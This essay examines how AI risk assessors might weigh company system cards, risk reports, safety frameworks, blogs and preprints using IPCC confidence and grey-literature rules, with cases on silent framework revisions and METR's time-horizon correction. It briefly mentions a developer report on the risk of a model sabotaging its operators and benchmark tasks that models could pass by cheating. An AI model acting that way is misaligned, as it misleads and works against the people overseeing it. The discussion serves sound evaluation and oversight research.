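# Developer-produced and grey literature as evidence for AI risk assessment

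## Confidence ratings and the documents in which AI evidence appears

Grey literature consists of documents published outside peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings, such as reports from companies, governments and research institutes. It provides an unusually large share of what is known about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the most capable systems hold much of the data about them and publish many of their findings in their own reports. Someone who wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon will often have to start with a document from the company that sells the model.

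The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for 195 member governments, has written rules for what counts as good evidence on a contested subject. Those rules can help gauge how far developer-produced and grey literature can support a scientific assessment.

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts weigh the existing literature for policymakers, without doing new research. They compare each study's result with others that support or contradict it, then judge how strongly the whole body of work supports a conclusion. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, the physical science volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment runs to around 3,000 pages, cites more than 14,000 papers, and drew more than 70,000 comments on three drafts. Similar but newer efforts on AI include the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations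 scientific panel.

A regulator applies a law to a case and permits, forbids or penalises, whereas *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of assessment as work that is relevant to policy but neutral about it. A regulator's decision can therefore be sensible even when it relies on evidence that an assessor would rate poorly. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That uncertainty is a good reason to add safeguards, but a poor basis for a confident finding that the models would or would not provide such help. The same source, the International AI Safety Report, calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early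 may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### The IPCC confidence scale

IPCC authors rate every key finding by judging the evidence for it and the agreement about it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out this approach in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and IPCC authors still used it in the sixth assessment, a decade later.

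Mastrandrea and colleagues describe evidence by its type, amount, quality and consistency. The type may be data, theory, models, expert judgment or an understanding of the mechanism at work. They use one term to summarize all four aspects (limited, medium or robust) and grade agreement as low, medium or high. They write that evidence is "generally" strongest when several independent lines of high-quality work point the same way. The word "generally" makes this guidance rather than a pass-or-fail test. But independence is listed alongside quality, so ten reports that repeat one measurement are still one line of evidence.

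The IPCC's criteria for grading evidence include neither peer review nor funding. A separate rule governs which literature IPCC authors may cite, but a cited source's grade depends on the quality of its evidence. A company report can therefore, in principle, be stronger evidence than a journal article.

The two grades form a grid of nine cells, from limited evidence with low agreement up to robust evidence with high agreement. Confidence rises in the same direction through five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. No formula turns a cell into a level. Two teams could look at medium evidence with medium agreement and reasonably choose different ratings. There are some rules, though:

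- If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team gives a level of confidence or a probability.
- If only one of those holds, the team gives a level or a probability when it can, and otherwise reports the two grades.
- If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports the two grades and gives no level at all.

Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to present findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they are presenting them.

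IPCC authors rate confidence separately from probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean fifty per cent. They express probabilities in other terms, such as "likely" for at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent, and should use these for an outcome only when their confidence in the underlying work is high or very high. They should also give what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, a description in the text of how the team got from the evidence to the rating. Groups tend to converge on a view and then grow overconfident in it, so the note suggests that each member write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

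Another provision directly relevant to AI is that authors should rate two findings separately when one holds only if the other does. "This model is safe to release because its safeguards work" is an example, since someone can be confident that working safeguards would make release safe without having evidence that the safeguards work.

### A climate finding on the grid

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation is the system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface of the Atlantic and cold water south at depth. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gives different confidence ratings to different claims about how it will change this century. The report assigns high confidence to the qualitative claim that the circulation will decline, because the process that would cause the decline is understood. It assigns medium confidence to the claim that the decline will not include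 an abrupt collapse before 2100, and low confidence to any figure for the size of the decline.

The rating for the past is the most instructive. In 2019 IPCC authors had medium confidence that the circulation had already weakened since the late nineteenth century. Two years later, after more research had come in, IPCC authors cut that to low. Agreement was poor, since one new reconstruction of the flow into the Nordic Seas showed no slowdown over 70 to 100 years, while a new compilation of indirect records put the circulation at its weakest in a thousand years. The evidence had also lost value, because many of the indirect records relied on an assumption, taken from models, that the circulation rises and falls with the sinking of water in the Labrador Sea. An array of instruments then measured only about 2 million cubic metres per second of overturning across the Labrador Sea, against nearly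 16 million between Greenland and Scotland. The series covered only 21 months, but it was enough to cast doubt on the assumption and on every record that relied on it, so those records were not the separate lines of evidence they had seemed to be.

The IPCC gives confidence levels here but leaves readers to infer the underlying ratings for evidence and agreement. MCCIP, a British body that reports on climate change at sea, publishes those ratings for its own statements about the same circulation. It assigns low evidence and low agreement to a general weakening since 1950, and high evidence and high agreement to a strengthening in the 1990s followed by a weakening until the early 2010s and a slight recovery. Oceanographers have measured the strength of the circulation directly only since 2004, so they must infer it for most of the period since 1950.

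### The documents that carry AI evidence

An assessor rating an AI finding this way would use different documents. Seven kinds matter most, and the system's developer writes three of them.

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The company's staff write and check it, sometimes with results from outside testers, and it usually appears with the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issues one at each release. For example, it published the card for Claude Opus 4.6 alongside the model in February 2026.

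Risk reports are newer. In them, a company covers its models as a group and argues for a conclusion about how much danger they pose, given what they can do and what the company does to contain them. Anthropic schedules one every three to six months. Its Risk Report of February 2026 runs to more than 100 pages, including an appendix that the public cannot read. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the next report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, a month earlier. In it, the company disclosed the serious lapse described in that headline.

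A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The company writes and approves the framework itself and can change it at any time. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, a little over two years after the first. It includes rules for redactions and external review of the company's risk reports. A framework is good evidence of what a company says it will do, but it is no evidence that the measures work. It can still influence other companies and legislation. Anthropic says it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces laws in California, New York and the European Union back to such documents.

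That GovAI piece is a research blog post. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, published the analysis as a web article in 2026. Companies, institutes and individuals all publish such posts. Colleagues may or may not read a draft first, and the author can publish within days of the event.

A preprint is a research paper made public before, or without, peer review. Researchers at universities, companies and institutes write them, and can post them online within days of finishing. Readers can tell little from the label about how much a text has been checked. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is available on a preprint server, yet outside specialists read its early drafts. The consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society.

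Third-party evaluators' reports come from organisations that test models or examine a developer's claims. The best known is METR, a research non-profit. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that the model would work against the people who run it. METR (2026) read the unredacted text, received a revised version from Anthropic on 3 March, and published its review on 12 March. This process looks much like journal refereeing, except that the first version was already public.

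METR's other review took longer, until 8 May, and was more critical. METR (2026) examined the part of the February Risk Report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own evaluations, supported it. In IPCC terms, there was agreement on the conclusion, but the evidence Anthropic had presented for it was not robust.

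Government institutes produce the remaining kind of document, and their own staff write it. Testing can begin before a model's release if the developer gives access, but the report can be published only after the institute clears it. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

### Why the journals lag

Very little of this evidence has appeared in journals, and the obvious reason is that journal publication is slow. The confidence scale is an example. The guidance note was finished in November 2010. *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, 2011) presented the same scheme in the journal *Climatic Change* nine months later, on 18 August 2011. Those nine months include the writing as well as the review, and other journals may be faster or slower. The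 delay hardly matters for climate science, because the ocean changes little in nine months.

Frontier AI models are replaced faster than that. If a team had started work on Claude Opus 4.6 when it came out in February 2026 and had taken the same nine months to publish, its article would appear in November. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 by late July, and Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the article would describe a model two releases behind the one on sale. An assessment adds further delay. For the physical science volume of its sixth assessment, the IPCC considered only literature that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, and a full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, as Pouget and colleagues note.

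This argument has limits. A paper on a testing method, or on a weakness that many models share, remains useful after the model it used is replaced. Faster journals would not solve the whole problem either, because referees would still lack data that companies hold. Pouget and colleagues give two reasons why assessors of advanced AI cannot rely on peer-reviewed work the way climate assessors do: researchers often publish important results outside peer review so that the results have an effect in time, and companies own much of the most current data on what the systems can do and how people use them.

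### Unreviewed, conflicted, dependent, unverifiable

Critics of company evidence tend to raise four distinct objections at once, and some documents warrant all four. A document is unreviewed if no independent expert checked it before publication. It is conflicted if the people who made it have a current interest that could impair their objectivity. Evidence is dependent if outsiders produced it but relied on access, data or logs that the developer controls. It is unverifiable if outside readers cannot check it because someone is withholding the model, the data or part of the text. These problems call for different remedies. For example, adding referees does not let readers check a redacted appendix, and releasing all the data does not remove a financial conflict of interest.

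The IPCC guidance note, which IPCC authors use to assess evidence, is itself grey literature, but only because it is unreviewed. Its first page carries a notice that it did not go through formal IPCC review. Its authors had nothing to sell and needed no company's permission, and anyone can follow the reasoning on the page.

The 2011 journal article is the closest example of a conflict of interest on its own. It passed peer review, is free to read, and required no privileged access. But all eight of its authors had been on the team of thirteen that wrote the note, so they were presenting their own work. Their interest was mild and not financial. The equivalent from an AI company would be a peer-reviewed paper about a model that anyone can download and test.

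An outside reviewer can still depend on the developer for evidence. METR's reviewers were free to criticize the Risk Report, and did, but they worked partly from non-public material that Anthropic had chosen to share, so readers cannot check every step. A study that used only a model's public interface would depend less on the developer, since any reader could repeat it for as long as the company kept that model available.

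A document can be unverifiable even when no developer is involved. Pouget and colleagues drew their recommendations from an expert workshop under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot check who held which view. The paper also did not go through a journal, so verification is not its only limitation, but the difficulty does not come from a conflict of interest or dependence on a developer. Company documents can also be reviewed without being publicly verifiable. Anthropic (2025) removed passages from the public version of a pilot risk report because they could help someone misuse a model or were commercially sensitive. An internal review team and METR, an outside organization, both saw the removed text, and Anthropic asked both whether the cuts were appropriate.

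## Grey literature: the IPCC rule and what it would admit

Annex 2 of the IPCC's procedures sets the rule on which literature IPCC authors may cite. Until 2011 the annex covered "non-published/non-peer-reviewed sources". The IPCC's *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (2010) says people often call these sources grey literature.

The slash in that phrase joins two kinds of grey literature, unreviewed documents and unpublished ones, which readers cannot obtain. Anthropic's system cards are published but unreviewed. A test result that a company shows only to a ministry is usually unpublished as well. The 2010 notes set a separate aim for each problem: authors should make sure the information is sound, and reviewers of the draft should be able to see every source.

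### The annex before 2011

The IPCC's *Procedures for Approving Methodology Reports*, which the Secretariat put before member governments in January 2003, contains an older version of Annex 2. The annex addressed a practical problem for authors assessing ways to cut emissions or adapt to climate change. They needed to know what companies were doing, and much of that information was in industry journals, internal publications, working papers and workshop proceedings.

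The governments let authors use such documents if they assessed each one critically and sent a copy of any unpublished source to the co-chairs in charge of the report. Authors had to include an English summary, the names of one or two people who could answer questions, and a note on whether the public could get the underlying data. The co-chairs sent copies to any reviewer who asked. Unreviewed sources went into the same reference list as journal articles, followed by a statement that they were not published.

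The older annex gave "case study materials from private sector sources" as its example of what authors might want. AI assessors need a company's own findings on whether its product is dangerous, which are much more sensitive than, say, a case study of how a firm insulated its factories. The annex also had no list of forbidden sources, so keeping out unreliable ones depended on whether authors checked them.

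### The glaciers and 2035

In 2007 one team of authors did not follow the IPCC rule. Their chapter on Asia in the IPCC's fourth assessment rated the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as very high if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. They cited a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation organisation. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which got it from Syed Hasnain, an Indian glaciologist who had not published it in a journal. Science 2.0's *InterAcademy Council Report Urges Fundamental Reform of IPCC* calls the magazine's claim speculation.

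Another figure in the same passage came from a 1996 report for UNESCO, in which the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov estimated that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC chapter used the same two areas but applied them to the Himalaya and gave the year as 2035, probably because someone had swapped the digits.

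The date looked more authoritative each time someone repeated it, although nobody had measured anything new. A magazine published a scientist's remark, an established organisation included the magazine's story in a report, and IPCC authors based a finding on that report. In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders expressed regret and said that the authors had applied the procedures poorly.

The IPCC now bars most magazine articles as sources, but that rule alone would not have prevented this error, because the authors cited WWF, and the IPCC still admits reports from such organisations. The rule would have helped only if the authors had traced WWF's reference to *New Scientist*, and authors who do that are already making the critical assessment that the older annex required. AI assessors can expect the same problem whenever a long, formal company report repeats a number from a blog post.

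### What the InterAcademy Council asked for

SCNAT's *Evaluation of the procedures to conduct IPCC assessment reports* records that the UN Secretary-General and the chairman of the IPCC asked for an independent review on 10 March 2010. They chose the InterAcademy Council, an Amsterdam-based organisation that produced reports on behalf of the world's science academies, to carry it out. Roseanne Diab, vice chair of the committee that wrote the Council's report, says in *Climate Change Research* (2011) that it dealt less with the immediate controversies than with how the IPCC governed itself and managed its reports.

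In its announcement, the InterAcademy Council judged the IPCC's review process thorough and said stronger enforcement of existing procedures could minimise errors. That fits the glacier case, where the authors had a suitable rule but did not follow it. The Council also called the use of grey literature controversial.

How much grey literature IPCC authors use depends on the subject. Edwards writes in *Peer Review* that journals have already reviewed most of the literature in IPCC assessments. Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk, whose figures the Council used, counted about 14,000 references in the IPCC's third assessment, from 2001. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references in the volume on physical science, 59 per cent in the volume on impacts and adaptation, and 36 per cent in the volume on cutting emissions. The remainder includes books as well as reports, so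 some of it was checked, and the figures are now a quarter of a century old. Authors relied least on journals in the volume on cutting emissions because they needed information about technologies, costs and policies that companies and governments held. The pattern is still useful for AI risk, which has more in common with that volume than with the one on physical science.

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) made one recommendation on literature, which asked for three additions to the IPCC's rules: more specific guidance on how to evaluate unreviewed sources, a list of unacceptable types, and a guarantee that unreviewed sources would be "appropriately flagged in the report". The IPCC (2011) recorded that governments meeting in Busan in October 2010 agreed with the recommendation and endorsed a guidance note on evaluating sources, and that in Abu Dhabi the following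 May they adopted a new Annex 2. The annex listed unacceptable types of source but had no clause on flagging.

The governments had also deleted the older requirement to state that an unreviewed source was not published. The rule they adopted gives readers no warning, although they had agreed that readers should get a clearer one, and the record of their decision contains no reason for this.

One argument for leaving the flag out is that readers may take "not peer reviewed" to mean "poor" even when the source is sound. Another is that a single list makes authors answerable for everything in it. The argument for a flag is that readers can rarely trace a source themselves, and a warning beside the 2035 claim might have made them more suspicious of it. For AI, the same flag would appear beside so many sources that readers would learn little from it. They would learn more from a note of who produced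 the document and whether that organisation sells the system described.

The IPCC adopted its revised procedures as a whole in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). A chronology from the IPCC (2026) shows no later amendment to Annex 2. In the same paper, the IPCC proposed twelve topics for a review of its rules, and only one, on Indigenous and local knowledge, concerned which literature to assess. The governments meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 left the review to future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026).

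### The current annex, clause by clause

Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature "if available". Journals lag so far behind new AI models that this preference would rarely exclude a system card. It would matter later, if the developer or someone else published a peer-reviewed paper on the same tests.

The annex then recognises that other sources provide "crucial information", including reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations, and conference proceedings. Including proceedings in this list fits AI poorly because the leading machine learning conferences referee their papers. An AI assessment that copied this wording would need to count those papers as peer-reviewed.

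Authors who use these other sources take on "an extra responsibility" to ensure their quality and validity. A footnote directs them to the 2010 notes, which make this more specific with eight groups of questions. Authors ask who produced the document, what it adds, and whether a journal article already has the same information. They look for other evidence that supports or contradicts it. They consider the writers' qualifications and ask who reviewed the text, how widely, and how credible those reviewers were. They also ask why the document exists, why it did not go to a journal, who paid for the research, and whether the researcher or publisher might seem to have an agenda and, if so, what caveats are needed.

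Some of the questions are easy to answer for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote it, paid for it and sells the model, so a caveat is needed. The IPCC's separate conflict-of-interest policy applies to the people who write its reports. The question about other evidence is harder, because an author would have to look for outside tests of the same capability and find out how far they agreed. The notes don't require any minimum number of favourable answers, so an author could answer every question unfavourably and still cite the card, provided the text explained why and added the caveats.

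Next in the annex, the IPCC states that newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources of scientific information, which leaves room for an exception. It makes no exception for blogs, social networking sites and broadcast media. It also rules out personal communications of scientific results, meaning results that a scientist passes on privately.

The annex also requires the author team to review the quality and validity of every source, including journal articles, before using it. If a source is neither publicly nor commercially available, authors must send a full reference and a copy to the Technical Support Unit, the office that assists their working group. The co-chairs show that copy to any reviewer who asks, and the Secretariat stores it after the report is published. If a source is not in English, authors must supply an English summary or abstract. All sources go into one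 reference list.

When the governments rewrote these duties, they dropped two items from the older annex: the names of people to contact and the note on whether the underlying data were public. The change may have made little difference to climate authors, but for AI the note on data would be one of the most useful lines in the file, because a developer can publish 200 pages of results and keep every test transcript private.

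The IPCC therefore tests sources for quality, access and format in one annex. For quality, it tells authors to assess each source and consider its funding and review. For access, it tells them to lodge copies, and it rejects personal communications, which leave a reviewer nothing to inspect. It rejects blogs and social media because of their format.

### Five AI documents under the annex

A system card in PDF is the simplest case. It is an industry report, so authors may cite it once they have assessed it. They do not need to submit a copy, because anyone can download it. It would appear in the reference list among the journal articles, distinguished only by the company's name.

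If the company puts the same text and tables on a web page instead, the quality of the evidence is the same. But the annex does not define a blog, so the authors must decide whether the page is a report or a blog post. Most would probably accept a page titled "system card". They would be less sure about a page of test results in the news section of a company's site, even if it were just as thorough.

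The IPCC rule excludes research blog posts, so an author could not cite a careful experiment that a company's scientists published on their blog, even with code and data. If they exported the same post to PDF and called it a technical report, it would become admissible. The rule also excludes blog posts by outside researchers. GovAI's analysis of Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy is a research blog post, so an assessment could cite the policy but not that independent commentary on it.

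The 2010 notes set deadlines for preprints under review. Assessment authors may use a preprint in the first and second drafts if it has been submitted to a journal and the support unit has a copy. For the final draft, a journal must have accepted it, and the authors must prove this with an editor's letter, a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or the journal's website. If the acceptance does not arrive in time, they must remove the reference and any statement supported only by it.

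The deadlines for papers in peer review are sensible protection against citing work that referees later reject. But many AI company papers never go to a journal, so the deadlines don't apply to them. A company paper that was never submitted anywhere could be admitted as an industry report, while a university preprint would be excluded if its referees were slow. An AI assessment could avoid this unequal treatment by applying the same quality questions to both and counting a pending review neither for nor against a paper.

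A test result that only a government has seen is the hardest case. If an official describes it to an author in conversation, it is a personal communication and the author cannot use it. If there is a written report, the annex lets the author use it by lodging a copy, which reviewers may ask to see. But the IPCC openly invites experts to sign up as reviewers, and a developer is unlikely to let a large, self-selected group read a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons. The government might not allow it either. In practice the result would stay out of the assessment, however good the test was. The assessment would lose information, but if it based a finding on the test, readers would have to trust evidence that not even the reviewers had seen.

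### When the document changes after publication

Journal publishers keep an article fixed and issue corrections separately, but companies can replace a file on their own website at any time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a preprint from the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how often readers would find out about such changes to developers' safety frameworks.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and anything the developers had published about revisions, such as changelogs or announcements. The collection has 43 framework files, but Zhu could not find three known versions. Zhu then took twelve pairs of consecutive versions, broke the older text in each pair into individual commitments and looked for each one in the newer text. This gave 710 commitment instances. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how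 binding the commitment was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the commitment or its general class but not what happened to it, the change was partially announced. If the account did not identify it at all, it was silent. This gives two rates:

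- The strict rate is silent plus partially announced changes, divided by all material changes. It came to 64 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 59 to 69.
- The lenient rate is silent changes alone, divided by all material changes. It came to 30 per cent.

Of the changes that Zhu traced, developers mentioned about a third only vaguely and 30 per cent not at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict rate, which counts vague mentions as silent, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

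Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that no one in a large company sees every change, so the people who write the changelog may record only the ones they knew about. That would produce gaps, but it would give no reason for weakenings to be left out more often than other changes. The second is that organisations may separate the image they present from what they do, which would make unfavourable changes harder to see. The difference between 70 and 52 per cent fits the second explanation better, though it is a descriptive comparison and cannot establish what anybody intended.

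The detail of an account mattered more than its form. Developers who listed more separate items left fewer changes unmentioned. Lists and prose announcements differed by only eight points, which could not be distinguished from chance with eight pairs. The clearest accounts were redlines, which are copies of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu found five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1, and the redline marked all five. A reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed one and learned too little about another.

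These figures have some weaknesses. A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, including on Anthropic's own documents. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and changed 56 of the codes for whether a developer had announced a change. In 46 of those cases "silent" became "partially announced", which lowers the lenient rate and leaves the strict rate unchanged. Three repeat runs by the same model agreed closely with one another on which changes were material, but less closely on the disputed cases of announcement. No second person coded the documents independently. The counting rules also affect the figures. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it grew stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and dividing one commitment into three can make one silent change count as three. The broad result, that readers cannot rely on companies' own accounts to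 find every change, seems safer than the exact percentages. Zhu has released the coding and the files' digital fingerprints so others can check the work.

The study leaves out system cards, so its 64 per cent figure is not an estimate for them. But it found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with different text at the same web address or under the same version label, a problem that could affect any document a company hosts. Two people who cited "the framework" by name and link could have read different documents. In a related case, Anthropic's changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

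New laws deal with only part of this. California requires large developers that materially modify a framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send each update to its AI Office. Zhu points out that neither requires developers to list every change. Readers may still have to find some changes themselves, even when a company explains why it revised its framework.

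The IPCC's storage duty would not help much here either. Under Annex 2, the Secretariat keeps only sources that are not publicly or commercially available. That is reasonable when most public sources are journal articles, but a company may change its public framework within a month of an author reading it. A more relevant part of the IPCC procedures says that for material in electronic form only, "a hard copy should be archived", and authors should cite where readers can find the material. That would cover web pages and unprinted PDFs, but the duty is loose. The annex on contributing authors' tasks repeats the request for a location and omits the hard copy.

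The IPCC keeps copies of sources partly so that it can correct its own mistakes. Its error protocol applies only to errors that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. Suppose an assessment reports that a company promised to pause training, and a reader finds no such promise on the company's website. The authors may have misread the framework, or the company may have changed it. Without a dated copy, nobody can tell which happened or whether the protocol applies. An AI assessment should therefore archive every web source it cites, public or not. Zhu stored each file as published, along with a SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Zhu did this alone for twelve companies, so an international body could do it too.

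### Whether to keep the ban on blogs

The best reason to distrust blogs is probably that posts can be edited after publication, but Zhu also found unannounced changes in formal documents with version numbers. If authors archive a copy of what they cite, a blog post is as stable a source as a PDF.

Supporters of the ban also argue that it is quick to apply. There are far more posts than any author team could assess, and a clear rule saves the team from defending hundreds of separate judgments about which ones were good enough. It also protects an assessment from critics, who would criticize a blog in the references as they criticized the magazine story behind the 2035 claim. The ban could also improve the evidence, because a laboratory that wants an assessor to use its result would have a reason to write it up properly, with named authors, a full method and a date.

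But a company can satisfy the ban by changing a file format, without adding any method. The ban would then do little to restrain developers, who have staff to produce formal reports, and would fall more heavily on small institutes and individual researchers who publish their criticism as posts. An assessment that already depends on companies for much of its evidence would lose some of the people who check them. It would also be harder to describe the companies accurately. Several of the accounts that Zhu compared with the frameworks are announcement posts. If a developer published its announcement on a blog, an author following the IPCC rule could not cite it, even to show that it left out a weakened commitment.

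AI assessments should not adopt the ban in its present form. Assessors could admit a post on the same terms as a company report if it has identifiable authors, a date and enough detail about its method for a specialist to judge the result. They would also have to keep a copy and answer the eight groups of questions from the 2010 notes. Most posts would fail, but the writers would at least learn what was missing. Checking posts this way would take more time than banning them, so an assessment with few staff might consider only posts that bear on a key finding.

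The IPCC's rule against citing personal communications should stay, since reviewers cannot examine a conversation. The annex does not distinguish between uses of social media posts, but an AI risk assessment should. A company executive's post can be good evidence that the company made a promise on a certain day, but it is very poor evidence that a model passed a safety test. An assessor who wants to report the test should ask for the document that the post is based on.

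## Peer review: what it checks and what it misses

The IPCC tells its authors to give priority to peer-reviewed literature, on the assumption that review makes a paper more reliable. In peer review, an editor or conference committee sends a manuscript to specialists who took no part in the work and uses their comments to decide whether to publish it. These referees mostly judge a written account of the research, so how well they protect readers depends on what the authors let them see.

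### What a referee can test

A referee of a machine-learning paper receives the manuscript, usually with appendices and sometimes with code and data. From the manuscript alone, the referee can check whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers, whether the authors compared their system with suitable alternatives, and whether the statistics suit the data. With code and data, the referee can also rerun the analysis, although few referees have time to repeat a large experiment. Referees generally have to trust that the authors ran the experiments they describe.

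Referees have to take much more on trust when a company keeps the model, training data and prompts private. They cannot repeat a test without access to the model. A high score might mean that the model had already seen the questions in training, which referees cannot rule out without the training data. A reassuringly low score on a dangerous task might mean that the testers used weak prompts.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company reporting that outside testers found no "uplift" above a threshold, meaning that the model gave no significant help with weapons of mass destruction. To evaluate this claim, a referee would need the test protocol, the range of questions and the reasons for the threshold. According to the paper, companies almost never publish the protocol or the reasons.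 Without them, a referee could object that the conclusion was too broad but could not check whether it was true.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that public information from AI companies rarely lets outsiders establish a test's exact conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from the auditing they recommend. But anyone can check how much detail a system card gives about its tests.

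### Journals, conferences and assessment drafts

A journal editor can return a paper to its authors several times and ask for new experiments. A conference committee has a fixed deadline, so its referees read several papers within weeks, the authors get a short period to respond, and a request for a year of extra work amounts to a rejection.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hides the names of authors and referees from each other. In 2019 it introduced a checklist on how others could reproduce a paper's results, which other major conferences later adopted. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that, despite these checklists, reproducibility remains optional and has no common standard for safety claims about the most advanced models.

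The IPCC adds another round of review after journal peer review. Its reviewers read drafts of the assessment and comment on whether the authors chose the right studies, summarised them correctly and gave a fair confidence rating. They can notice that one result conflicts with ten others, which the referee of a single paper may miss. But they do not repeat the experiments, and despite their review, one assessment included the false claim that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035.

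If an AI assessment cited a system card, peer review of the assessment could be the card's first outside review. Most reviewers would see only the assessment's summary of the card, and those who opened the card would find the same gaps that a conference referee would.

### METR's time horizons

METR released its best-known study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), as a blog post and preprint in March 2025. Policymakers and journalists were using it well before NeurIPS published it in the main track of its 2025 proceedings. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 software tasks and estimated how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by timing people who attempted it. They then measured how often AI models succeeded. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Among leading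 models, this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results. The probability of success on a task of length t is σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

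METR intended to choose the h and β that made the recorded successes and failures most probable, but its model also included a penalty on β² (a form of regularization), which favoured shallow curves. METR (2026) explained that for the strongest models the shallower curve reached the 50 per cent mark too far out, overstating their horizons. When METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, recent models' 50 per cent horizons fell by up to 20 per cent. Earlier models' 50 per cent horizons changed less, although their 80 per cent horizons changed more.

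The correction applied to the current figures on METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By then METR was using a newer set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, instead of the conference paper's 170. METR wrote that its model had used the penalty until 3 March, which suggests that the fault was already present when the referees read the paper. Kwa and colleagues had reported that the growth trend was "not sensitive" to regularization. They could be right even if the newest values were wrong, because a 20 per cent error makes little difference to a trend that runs from seconds to hours.

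The mistake also became more important after the review. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, at about 110 minutes, well within the range of their tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a corrected horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, close to the end of the range, where there are few tasks to determine the shape of the curve. That model did not exist at the time of the review, so the referees could not have checked its value.

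METR openly lists the correction among its publications in its *Progress Report* (2026). But in its explanation, METR does not identify who found the fault, so readers cannot tell whether it was the conference referees, METR's staff or an outside critic.

METR's revisions in January had moved some results more than the statistical mistake did. METR (2026) removed 15 of the original tasks and revised another 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could pass by cheating, or the scoring program had errors. It also added 73 tasks and switched testing software. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most new estimates were within the old margins of error, and some of the movement came from the new tasks and from chance.

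An outsider would have had trouble finding the faulty tasks, because METR keeps about 85 per cent of the current set private to stop models from training on them. It does publish its analysis code and the results of each run. The preprint *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, uses those results to test the method.

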